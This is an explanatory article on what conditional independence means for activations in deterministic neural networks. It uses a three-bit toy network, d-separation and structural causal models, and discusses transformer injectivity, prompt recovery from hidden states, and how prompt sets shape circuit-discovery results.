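# What conditional independence means inside deterministic neural networks

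## Networks as graphs of functions, and what conditional independence says

Two uncertain quantities A and B are conditionally independent given C if, for someone who already knows C, learning B does not change the probabilities of A. For example, children with bigger shoes tend to have bigger vocabularies, but among children of the same age, shoe size is a poor guide to vocabulary, so the two are roughly independent given age. Researchers who study the inside of artificial neural networks would like to make similar statements about a network's parts, such as that two groups of units do separate jobs, or that one unit affects the output only through another. But a trained network is usually deterministic. Its weights are fixed, it takes no random steps, and the input determines every number it computes. Any two internal quantities are therefore independent given the exact input, whatever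 the network does, so a useful claim has to leave something free to vary.

### Activations and arrows

A neural network consists of units, each of which takes in numbers and outputs one number. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The activation of a unit or group of units is its value when the network processes an input.

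In a feed-forward network, values travel only from the input towards the output. We can draw the network as a directed graph, with a node for each activation and an arrow from P to Q wherever the computation of Q uses P directly. P is then a parent of Q, and every node we can reach by following arrows from P is a descendant of P. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting node, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. In the lecture handout *DAG networks*, Fleuret writes the computation as a series of steps, x(1) = φ(1)(x(0); w(1)), then x(2) = φ(2)(x(0), x(1); w(2)), and so on to the output, where x(0) is the input and the w's are weights. Substituting each step into the next turns every activation into a function of the input alone.

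Most architectures fit this description. Recurrent networks contain loops because they feed activations back into themselves, but *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treats them the same way after unrolling them in time, with a separate copy of the units for each step. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, each activation has a position in the text as well as a layer. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that activations at a later position are never parents of activations at an earlier one.

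A very small network will do for the arithmetic. It has three input bits, X1, X2 and X3, two hidden units and one output:

A = ReLU(X1 + X2 − 1)
B = ReLU(X2 + X3 − 1)
S = A + B

The sum inside A is −1, 0 or 1, so A equals 1 when X1 and X2 are both 1, and equals 0 otherwise. B does the same for X2 and X3. The arrows run from X1 and X2 to A, from X2 and X3 to B, and from A and B to S. Eight inputs are possible, and this table is a complete description of the network's behaviour:

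| X1 | X2 | X3 | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### When an activation is a random variable

The table contains no probabilities. In probability theory, a random variable is a function that assigns a value to every outcome in a set, where each outcome has a probability. For a die roll, the outcomes are the six faces, and "1 if the face is even, 0 if it is odd" is a random variable. This function is deterministic, and the only randomness is in which face comes up.

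The activation A already is a function, on the eight inputs. It becomes a random variable when those inputs receive probabilities, in other words when someone specifies an input distribution. Suppose that the three bits are fair and independent, like three coin tosses. Every row of the table then has probability 1/8, and counting rows gives the joint distribution of A and B:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 | Total |
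|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 5/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| A = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Two random variables are independent if every joint probability equals the product of the separate ones. Here the product for A = 1 and B = 1 is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the joint probability in the table is 1/8, so A and B are dependent. Seeing A = 1 raises the probability of B = 1 from 1/4 to 1/2, and seeing A = 0 lowers it to 1/6. A and B are dependent because both use X2, even though no arrow runs between them.

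The conditional version, in the form that Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Semantic Separation*, give it, requires that

P(A = a | B = b, C = c) = P(A = a | C = c)

for all values a, b and c (leaving aside combinations of b and c that never occur). The equation either holds or fails. Conditional mutual information measures how badly it fails, as the average number of bits that B carries about A for someone who knows C:

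I(A; B | C) = Σ P(c) Σ P(a, b | c) log₂ [ P(a, b | c) / ( P(a | c) P(b | c) ) ]

The outer sum runs over the values of C, and the inner sum runs over the values of A and B. The result is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C. Without C, the formula reduces to ordinary mutual information.

For the running example without a condition, the cell A = B = 1 contributes 1/8 × log₂ 2 = 0.125. The two cells where A and B differ contribute 1/8 × log₂ (2/3) = −0.073 each, and the cell A = B = 0 contributes 5/8 × log₂ (10/9) = 0.095. The total is 0.074 bits. The uncertainty about A alone is 0.811 bits, so knowing B removes about a tenth of it.

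Now suppose we condition on X2. If X2 = 0, A and B are both 0. If X2 = 1, A equals X1 and B equals X3, which are independent coin tosses. In either case B carries no information about A, so I(A; B | X2) = 0.

Conditioning on the output S instead increases the information that A and B share. If S = 0, both units are 0, and if S = 2, both are 1, so B gives no further information about A. If S = 1, which has probability 1/4, exactly one unit is on, and each is equally likely to be that one. Seeing B then determines A, which gives one full bit of information. The average over S is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 bits, more than three times what A and B share when S is unknown.

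### Reading independences from a graph

Both effects are visible in the arrows, and the theory that connects arrows with independences is older than modern neural networks. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the biologist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. Causal modelling today usually uses structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each computing the variable from its parents and a noise term. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a student's focus equals sleep plus noise, and the student's test score equals 0.6 times focus plus 0.4 times study time plus noise. The noise stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as stress, distractions or measurement error. Private noise is a noise term that enters only one variable and is independent of all the other noise terms.

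Private noise yields the Markov condition, under which each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Once its parents are fixed, a variable can vary only through its own noise, which is unrelated to its non-descendants. In the student example, someone who knows focus and study time learns nothing more about the score from hours of sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* shows that the joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable, P(X1, …, Xn) = Π P(Xi | parents of Xi). If the variables are ordered so that causes precede effects, the joint probability can be written as a product in which each variable is conditioned on all the earlier ones. The Markov condition then lets us drop every earlier variable that is not a parent.

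Many further independences follow from this condition, and d-separation is the path rule that finds them. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) credits it to Verma and Pearl in 1988. The rule looks at every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows while travelling but noting how they meet at each node in between. Three patterns are possible, and Zhang and colleagues illustrate them from student life:

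- Chain, P → Q → R. Finals season changes the number of students on campus, and that number changes the sales of bubble tea. Conditioning on Q blocks the path.
- Fork, P ← Q → R. A heavy course load raises caffeine consumption and lowers grades. Conditioning on Q blocks the path here too.
- Collider, P → Q ← R. Procrastination and test anxiety both affect exam grades. The path is blocked from the start, and conditioning on Q, or on a descendant of Q, opens it. Among students with low grades, those who did not procrastinate are more likely to be anxious.

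Two variables are d-separated if the variables we condition on block every path between them. In the running example, knowing X2 removed the dependence between A and B because A ← X2 → B is a fork, and knowing S increased it because A → S ← B is a collider.

X1 and S can remain dependent after conditioning on A. Conditioning on A blocks the chain X1 → A → S, but A is also a collider on the path X1 → A ← X2 → B → S, so conditioning on it opens that path. Given A = 0, X1 = 1 implies that X2 = 0, so S must be 0, whereas X1 = 0 leaves a 1/4 chance that S = 1. Conditioning on both A and B blocks both paths.

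Zhang and colleagues also give d-separation a meaning that does not involve probability. They hold some nodes of the graph at fixed values and change a node u by altering noise terms at u or upstream of it. If this changes a held node, they repair that node by altering noise terms at or above it, and continue until every held node has its fixed value again. They proved, and checked by computer, that u and v are d-separated exactly when v keeps its value through every such procedure, for every choice of functions that fits the graph. For example, let w be a collider that is 1 when its parents u and v differ and 0 when they agree, and suppose w is held at 1. Switching u from 0 to 1 changes w to 0, and switching v from 1 to 0 is one way to restore it, so u and v are connected. A trained network has no noise terms on its inner nodes, although the procedure requires one at every node, and it has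 one particular set of functions, while the theorem covers all functions that fit the graph.

If two variables are d-separated in a graph, they are probabilistically independent in every distribution that satisfies the Markov condition for that graph. Zhang and colleagues report Pearl's result that if the variables are not d-separated, they are dependent in at least one such distribution, but they may still be independent in others. Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in a given distribution corresponds to a d-separation in the graph.

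The standard way to violate faithfulness is through cancellation. McGrath and colleagues describe a toy circuit in which y = x + f and f = −x. Here x affects y both directly and through f, but the two effects cancel, so y is always 0 and therefore independent of x. The online notes *Graphical Causal Models* defend faithfulness by arguing that a violation requires an "elaborate conspiracy" among the conditional distributions, which almost any change would destroy. For example, replacing −x with −0.9x restores the dependence. This defence is weaker for trained networks than for nature, since training adjusts all the functions together. McGrath and colleagues found that late layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters often lower the score of the word the model is about to predict, and lower it less when the researchers disable an earlier layer that promotes that word. This cancellation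 is only partial, so it doesn't strictly violate faithfulness, but it suggests that near-violations need not be rare coincidences. Fixed functions also produce exact violations without cancellation.

### The network as a causal model

In 2019, Chattopadhyay and colleagues called the step from graphs of this kind to neural networks trivial, since the layers of a feed-forward network supply the structural equations and outside random variables act only on the input units. These outside variables may affect several input units at once, as when one object in a photograph determines many neighbouring pixels, and then the noise is not private to each unit. McGrath and colleagues state the correspondence in full. A structural causal model has exogenous variables, which come from outside, endogenous variables, which the equations determine, a set of deterministic functions, and a probability distribution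 over the exogenous variables. In a network, the input (the three bits in the running example) is exogenous, and the activations and output (A, B and S) are endogenous.

Treating a network as a deterministic structural causal model gives a definite meaning to the question of what would happen inside the computation if someone changed one part of it. As Asiaee (2026) states in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, this does not imply that the network has recovered causes in the outside world. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use such changes to define parents: Y is a parent of X if, for some setting of all the other variables, changing Y changes X. A connection with weight zero therefore does not count as an arrow.

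Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network arrives at its outputs. Unlike epidemiologists, they know every equation exactly and can read or overwrite any variable. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab have called the situation something of a paradox, because a network's behaviour is in one sense easy to explain by walking through the operations, but doing so does not reveal whether the model is safe to deploy. The lists of weights are too long and mean too little, so people want a shorter account of which parts matter to which.

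*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the simple example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at one location, keeps z at another, and then adds the two. Part of this hypothesis is that z is irrelevant to what the first location contributes. If such claims hold, an analyst can study one piece of a network and ignore the rest. Conditional independence seems like the natural way to express such claims, and analysts can estimate it from recorded activations without interfering with the network.

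But recordings can mislead us about causes. The 2021 paper notes that, in the same example, activations at the first location may correlate with z even though the network doesn't use z there. For the same reason, a probe, which is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations, can succeed by using information that the network never uses. In the running example, too, A and B share 0.074 bits of mutual information although neither unit influences the other. This mutual information depends on the input distribution. If X2 were always 1 and the other two bits remained fair and independent, A and B would be independent even with the same weights.

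The weights do not settle whether two activations are independent, and the literature on networks as causal models handles probability in different ways. Geiger and colleagues deliberately left probability out of their 2025 theory because the networks they study are deterministic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) keeps it but places it outside the network, because for a fixed input and a fixed intervention the internal state is a list of values, which becomes random only when an experimenter samples inputs and interventions. Even a language model, which outputs probabilities for the next word, computes them as a fixed function of the preceding text. Anyone who calls two activations independent or dependent therefore first has to say what is random in the trained network.

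## Why conditioning on the input makes every claim true

We can prove in a few lines that all activations are independent given the input, and the same proof works for many conditions that look much weaker than knowing the whole input.

### The proof and its converse

Let A = f(X) and B = g(X), where X is the whole input. Anyone who knows that X = x can compute f(x), so

P(A = a | X = x) = 1 if a = f(x), and 0 otherwise.

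P(A = a | B = g(x), X = x) equals P(A = a | X = x), which is either 1 or 0, so A and B are independent given X.

The argument never uses g, so B can be anything, including a quantity outside the network. For example, let Y be the correct label of a photograph X, and let φ(X) be a network's internal representation of the photograph. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives I(Y; φ(X) | X) = 0. This equation holds whether the classifier never makes a mistake or has random weights.

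The proof also works in terms of entropy. I(A; B | X) cannot exceed H(A | X), the uncertainty about A that remains once X is known. In *Improving the Trainability of Deep Neural Networks through Layerwise Batch-Entropy Regularization* (2022), H(A | X) represents external information, such as noise, that enters between the input and a layer. A deterministic network adds no such information, so H(A | X) is zero, and therefore I(A; B | X) is too.

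Real-valued activations need a slightly more general definition, because a single value may have probability zero. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) defines A as independent of B given C if, for every set of values, the probability that A lies in the set, given B and C, depends only on C. If A = f(X) and C = X, this probability is 1 when f(X) lies in the set and 0 when it does not. It therefore depends only on X, so A is independent of B given X.

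The same problem arises without probability. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) defines variation independence, which considers only which values are possible. A is variation independent of B given C if the set of possible values of A given B and C depends only on C. In the running example, A and B are variation independent without any condition because all four combinations of 0 and 1 occur, even though they have 0.074 bits of mutual information. Given the input, A has only one possible value, so the independence is again automatic. *Abstract Markov Random Fields* (2024) sets out the usual axioms for conditional independence in a general form. Under one of them, called redundancy, a variable that the condition determines is independent of everything else given that condition. Any other notion of independence that obeys these axioms therefore has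 the same problem.

Since B can be anything, it can be A itself, so A is independent of itself given X. Someone who knows X already knows A, so they learn nothing from being told A.

The converse is also true. Suppose that A is independent of itself given X. Then for every value a and every input x,

P(A = a | x) = P(A = a and A = a | x) = P(A = a | x)².

A probability that equals its own square must be 0 or 1, so each input determines A (leaving aside inputs of probability zero). In the running example, X2 alone does not determine A. Given X2 = 1, the probability that A = 1 is 1/2, which does not equal its square, 1/4, so A is not independent of itself given X2.

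"A is independent of itself given X" means the same as "A is a deterministic function of X". Someone who reports that two parts of a network are independent given the input is saying, at most, that one or both of them involve no random step.

### Full layers and skip connections

The proof requires only that the condition fixes A, so the condition need not be the input. A full layer is a set of activations that all later computation passes through. It fixes every later activation, so given a full layer, every later activation is independent of every earlier one. In the running example, A and B together form a full layer, so S is independent of the three bits given both.

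A network with layers L1, L2, …, Lm forms the chain X → L1 → L2 → … → Lm. Given the layer just before it, each layer is independent of all earlier ones, whatever the weights. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of work that tracks information through layers, notes that the chain also holds for stochastic networks. If each layer adds fresh noise, a layer still varies when we know the previous one, but that variation is independent of everything earlier.

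One consequence is the data processing inequality, I(X; L1) ≥ I(X; L2) ≥ …, which means that no layer has more information about the input than the layer before it (for real-valued activations, these quantities can all be infinite). No set of weights can violate this inequality, so published estimates that violate it must contain measurement errors. The review traces the violations to the way the information was estimated. For instance, when activations are sorted into coarse bins, a narrow layer has fewer possible combinations of bins than a wide one, so it can appear to have less information than a wider layer after it.

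A skip connection carries values past a layer, so that layer is no longer full. Suppose the running example's output becomes S′ = A + B + X1. When A and B are both 0, which happens for five of the eight inputs, S′ equals X1, and X1 is 1 for two of those five. For the other three inputs, A and B determine X1. S′ and X1 therefore share 5/8 × 0.971 = 0.607 bits given A and B, whereas S and X1 shared none. To restore independence, we have to condition on everything that passes from the earlier part to the later part, here A, B and X1.

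The same thing happens in U-Nets, image-processing networks with skip connections from early layers to late ones. Experiments in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) confirmed the authors' expectation that some of the inequalities fail there.

Transformers have skip connections around every component. Each block takes in a matrix with one row of numbers per token (a word or piece of a word). The block adds to this matrix the output of an attention step, which moves information between rows, and then the output of a small feed-forward network, which processes each row separately. The matrix that leaves the block is a full layer because the next block receives nothing else, but the attention output is not, because the original matrix travels around it. The chain therefore holds from block to block, but only if we condition on the rows for all the tokens. The arrows alone don't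 guarantee that a single row is enough, because attention in the next block also reads the other rows.

### A single unit can identify the input

A condition can also fix every value in the network without lying on the path of the computation. If C takes a different value for every possible input, then C identifies the input, so any function of X is also a function of C. Everything in the network is then independent of everything else given C.

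To see how easily this happens, add a unit z = w1X1 + w2X2 + w3X3 to the running example. A and B do not read z, and z does not read them. The table compares two sets of weights for z:

| X1 X2 X3 | A | B | z with weights 1, 1, 1 | z with weights 1, 1.001, 1.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.003 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.001 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.004 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
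| 101 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.003 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.001 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.004 |

With equal weights, z counts the bits that are 1. If z is 0, 1 or 3, it fixes both A and B. If z = 2, which has probability 3/8, three inputs remain, and the pair (A, B) is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 0). The uncertainty is then 0.918 bits for A, 0.918 bits for B and log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits for the pair, so the mutual information between A and B is 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585 = 0.252 bits. Averaging over z gives I(A; B | z) = 3/8 × 0.252 = 0.094 bits.

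With weights 1, 1.001 and 1.003, all eight values of z differ, so z identifies the input and I(A; B | z) is exactly 0. Changing the weights of an unrelated unit by at most 0.3% has removed all the conditional dependence between A and B, even though A and B are unchanged. Rounding z to two decimal places would restore all of it.

The equal weights are the unusual case. Two inputs x and x′ give the same z only if w1(x1 − x1′) + w2(x2 − x2′) + w3(x3 − x3′) = 0. This equation defines a plane in the three-dimensional space of weights, and the 28 pairs of inputs produce only 13 different planes. If we draw the weights from a continuous distribution, the probability that they lie on any of these planes is zero.

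### Why the hidden states of language models identify the prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a result of this kind for transformers. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their function maps a prompt (a sequence of tokens) to the last-token state, which is the row of numbers at the final position that the model uses to compute next-token probabilities.

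The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, at least four numbers per row and at least one attention head per block. The initial weights must be drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must take a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one over the initial weights, no two different prompts produce the same last-token state after training.

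The main assumption is that every component is real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes it near each point. A real-analytic function on the space of weights is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token states is such a function. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts proves that the distance is not zero everywhere, and Nikolaou and colleagues constructed one. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, the blocks can pass the token and position codes through unchanged. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first mismatch to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that cause any collision still have volume zero, like the 13 planes for z. Gradient descent can reach those weights only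 from a set of starting points that also has volume zero.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to each layer separately. At a given layer, either some pair of prompts collides for every choice of weights, or collisions occur only on a set of volume zero. The paper also names common training practices that fall outside the proof, including gradient clipping and low-precision updates.

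ReLU is also excluded because it is not analytic at zero. For example, ReLU(X1 + X2 − 1.5) is zero for three of the four combinations of X1 and X2, and remains zero for all three after any small change to the weights. Such collisions therefore occupy a region of weight space with positive volume. This exclusion matters little for current language models, since all 18 that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed for the 2026 conference version use analytic activation functions.

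They also searched for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion comparisons. No two states were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, their threshold for a collision, in any model or layer. In the final layer, the smallest distance was 0.620 for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.020 for Phi-4-mini. Then they took the 10 prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again finding no collisions. These searches covered only a tiny part of all possible prompts.

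Many people disbelieved the paper. A blog post with the same title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, describes thousands of social media users posting screenshots of different prompts that received the same answer. The theorem is about hidden states, so different prompts can receive the same answer without contradicting it. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this by putting 10,000 different passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The next word was always "dog", but the final-layer states were all at least 3.494 apart in each of three models.

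Another objection is that normalization and attention can send different vectors to the same result. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) accepts this and therefore calls transformers invertible only when restricted to the inputs they actually receive. The blog post adds that the restricted result is not so surprising, because the prompts form a discrete set and the states lie in a continuous, high-dimensional space. It regards the collision search as a sanity check, partly because the threshold of 10⁻⁶ is somewhat arbitrary. Its conclusion that models with ReLU or rounded numbers will not be injective goes too far, because the theorem does not cover those models.

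The identification can also work in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt one token at a time by trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in about 28 seconds each. SipIt needs the states at every position of a layer. The theorem implies that the last state is enough in principle, but they left an efficient method for that case to future work. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that any system that stores or transmits hidden states handles a "functionally lossless copy" of the user's text.

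### How far rounding restores content

Computers store activations with limited precision, so the theorem about real numbers does not establish what happens in a running model. The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token of a prompt contributes almost 17 bits. There are therefore more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, which means that some different prompts must produce the same state. Nearly all of these prompts are random strings that nobody would type. The count also applies only to the last token's state, because a full layer gains another 65,536 bits with every token.

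Limited precision can also give more orderly prompts the same state. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that the last-token states of certain nearly identical sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, until floating-point numbers cannot distinguish them. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) shows that a transformer with precision ε that receives m vectors, each of dimension d and norm at most r, can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) inputs. For typical values of d, this bound is far larger than the number of token sequences of length m, so it does not by itself imply that any two sequences share a state.

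On ordinary text, states merge only when rounding is severe. Von Strauss ran Llama and Qwen models on prompts from a collection of 100,000 film reviews and web texts, and found no collisions at 16 bits or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Rounding cannot merge two states if it moves each by less than half the smallest distance between any two states, and in the deeper layers the 4-bit steps were too large to guarantee this. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights and not the activations.

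The absence of collisions is a problem for an analyst with recorded data. Suppose that 100,000 prompts produce 100,000 different last-token states. Each state then has only one observation, so the estimated conditional mutual information between any two quantities given the state is zero, even if one of them is a column of random numbers.

### Telling empty claims from substantive ones

We can recognize an empty claim by asking whether different weights could have made it false. The following table applies this question to the running example, using the original output S = A + B:

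| Quantities | Condition | Shared bits | Could other weights in A, B and S change this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | X1, X2, X3 | 0 | No |
| S and X1 | A and B | 0 | No |
| A and B | z with weights 1, 1.001, 1.003 | 0 | No |
| A and B | X2 | 0 | Yes |
| A and B | z with weights 1, 1, 1 | 0.094 | Yes |
| S and X1 | A | 0.082 | Yes |

Four of the six rows show zero bits, but only the independence of A and B given X2 describes how this particular network works. If A were ReLU(X1 + X2 + X3 − 2) instead, it would share the input X3 with B, and their mutual information given X2 would be 0.156 bits.

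In a transformer with exact real-valued activations, a claim is empty if it conditions on the prompt, on all the token rows between two blocks, or on the last-token state of a layer where the injectivity result holds. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the proof extends the injectivity result to the model's output probabilities. Two activations are then independent given the exact list of next-token probabilities. They can still be dependent given only the most likely next word, because many prompts lead to the same word. They can also be dependent given only part of a layer, or a coarse feature that many inputs share.

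## Treating the input as random

When several inputs satisfy a condition, whether two activations A and B are independent given that condition depends on how often each of those inputs occurs. The distribution of inputs in the data gives these frequencies. The probability that A = a and B = b is then the total probability of the inputs for which the network's weights produce those two values.

For the running example, we can write down exactly what it takes for A and B to be independent given X2. As before, only the inputs with X2 = 1 matter, where A equals X1 and B equals X3. The four combinations of A and B come from the inputs 010, 011, 110 and 111. Two bits are independent exactly when the two diagonals of their joint probability table have the same product, so the claim holds if and only if

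P(111) × P(010) = P(110) × P(011).

Different weights could give a different equation, but whether this one holds depends only on the data. It holds whenever the three bits are independent, whatever their individual frequencies, and it can fail when they are not. The claim that A is independent of B given X2 is therefore about both the network and the data.

### The same weights with different data

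The following table keeps the weights fixed and changes only the inputs:

| Data | Bits shared by A and B | Bits shared given X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three fair, independent bits | 0.074 | 0 |
| X1 and X3 agree in 90% of inputs | 0.536 | 0.266 |
| X2 is always 1, the other bits are fair and independent | 0 | 0 |
| Fair, independent bits, but only inputs with S = 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, each bit is still fair and X2 is still independent of the other two. When X2 = 1, knowing B lets you guess A correctly 90% of the time and reduces the uncertainty about A from 1 bit to 0.469. A and B therefore share 0.531 bits in that case. Since X2 = 1 half the time, the average over X2 is 0.266 bits.

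Correlated inputs act as a common cause of the activations that use them. Suppose that X1 and X3 indicate whether two words occur in an article, and that both words are typical of the same topic. If the topic is present in half of all articles and each bit independently matches it with probability 0.947, the two bits agree 90% of the time. A and B are then independent given X2 and the topic. This independence is not trivial, because A can still vary when X2 and the topic are fixed. However, the topic is not a node in the network, so an analyst can't find it by inspecting the weights. Conditioning on X1 and X2 would also remove the dependence, but only because those two bits determine A.

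Merging two datasets can also create a common cause. Suppose that X2 is always 1, and that X1 and X3 are each 1 in 90% of the prompts in one dataset and in 10% of the prompts in another. If X1 and X3 are independent within each dataset, so are A and B. But in an equal mixture, A and B have 0.32 bits of mutual information, because each is evidence of which dataset a prompt came from.

The third row shows how a narrow prompt set can hide a dependence. A and B both use X2, but X2 can't make them vary together if it never varies. The dependence is also easy to miss if X2 varies only a little. When X2 = 1 in 90% of the prompts, A and B share 0.006 bits, which a standard test on 100 prompts would usually fail to detect.

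In the fourth row, selecting on the output creates a dependence. S is a collider, and when it is 1, A fixes B. An analyst who keeps only the prompts that a model answers correctly may create such a dependence without meaning to. A less strict selection than the one in the table can also create one. Keeping every input with S > 0 leaves all the inputs with X2 = 1 except 010, and removing that one input raises the shared information from 0 to 0.252 bits.

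### How prompt sets affect circuits

Similar problems arise in research on circuits, the parts of a network's graph that researchers consider responsible for particular behaviours. To find a circuit, researchers usually collect prompts for a task, estimate how much each edge affects the output, average these estimates over the prompts, and keep the highest-ranking edges. This procedure returns one circuit per dataset, even if the model processes some prompts differently from others.

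In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how far such circuits apply beyond the prompts used to find them. They wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, with 600 prompts per variant for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. To measure faithfulness, they disabled everything outside the circuit and compared the result with the full model. A score of 1 means the circuit alone matches the full model's behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than a model with the circuit disabled too.

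Among 136 pairs of variants across three language models, the circuits transferred in both directions in only 43 cases, in one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. When the task was to recall which object was in a given box, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Prompts that always ask about the first object may hide parts of the mechanism, much as prompts with X2 = 1 hide the dependence between A and B.

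A broader dataset does not necessarily help. Rai and colleagues also looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of arithmetic and box prompts. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, even though the arithmetic-only circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box-only circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 55% only to the box circuit, 15% only to the arithmetic circuit and 2% to neither. A reader could not tell from its high scores that it combined two mechanisms. These experiments measure causal effects, not statistical independence, but they show that claims about which parts of a network matter can also depend on the prompts.

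In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) compared groups of inputs to a small trained network with eight hidden neurons, which sorted points in the plane into four quadrants. For each quadrant, Bleher gradually changed the inputs to suppress a group of neurons and recorded a link if another neuron's activation changed significantly. The resulting structures contained 24, 220, 132 and 38 neurons and links, although the weights were the same for all four. Untrained networks gave structures of similar size, so the size is not evidence that the network learned the links.

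### One input node or several

How we draw the input determines which of these problems the graph can show. If a single node X represents the whole input, the graph is A ← X → B. This graph implies that A and B are independent given X, which is the empty claim from the previous section. It implies nothing about X2 because X2 has no node of its own.

If X1, X2 and X3 are separate nodes, the graph implies the more useful claim that A and B are independent given X2. But since no arrows connect the three nodes, the Markov condition requires the bits to be mutually independent. This is an assumption about the data, and the network's weights are not evidence for it. If X1 and X3 are correlated, the graph needs an arrow between them or a common cause U. With a common cause, the path A ← X1 ← U → X3 → B is open even if we condition on X2, so the graph no longer implies that A and B are independent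 given X2.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose the version with a common cause, and assumed that input features don't cause each other. Under this assumption, changing one pixel by hand doesn't affect the distribution of the others. In the running example with 90% agreement, setting X1 to 0 gives an average output of 0.25, and setting it to 1 gives 0.75, an effect of 0.5. If we instead average the output over observed inputs with X1 = 0 and over those with X1 = 1, we get 0.05 and 0.95, a difference of 0.9. The extra 0.4 arises because X3 usually changes along with X1.

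Their method still needs the correlations among the other inputs, because these affect the average output of a nonlinear network. They approximated that average as

E[f] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) Σ),

where μ contains the mean inputs after the change, Σ contains their covariances, and ∇²f contains the second derivatives of the output. For example, if the output were the product X1X3, the formula would give the product of the two means plus the covariance, which is exact. The paper points out that its assumption fails when a network predicts a sequence and receives its own outputs as later inputs, since earlier inputs then cause later ones.

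In *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) argued that the causal graph of a network should include arrows between input features that affect one another. In their example, a network predicts income from education, job role and socioeconomic status. Status influences education and job role in the real world, but an ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so an analysis of the network alone misses the part of status's effect that passes through education and job role. They added trainable connections between the input neurons, following a known or partly known causal graph. Their method assumes there are no hidden common causes, whereas the 2019 method allows for them.

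Reddy and colleagues also report an opposing argument from work on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. Calculating these values involves filling in some features as if they were missing. The argument is that the replacements should ignore correlations with the known features, because an ordinary network has no causal connections between its inputs. That is reasonable for predicting how the network would respond to a change in one feature. But an independence claim is about how activations vary together on actual inputs, so it must account for those correlations.

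### Testing for independence with limited data

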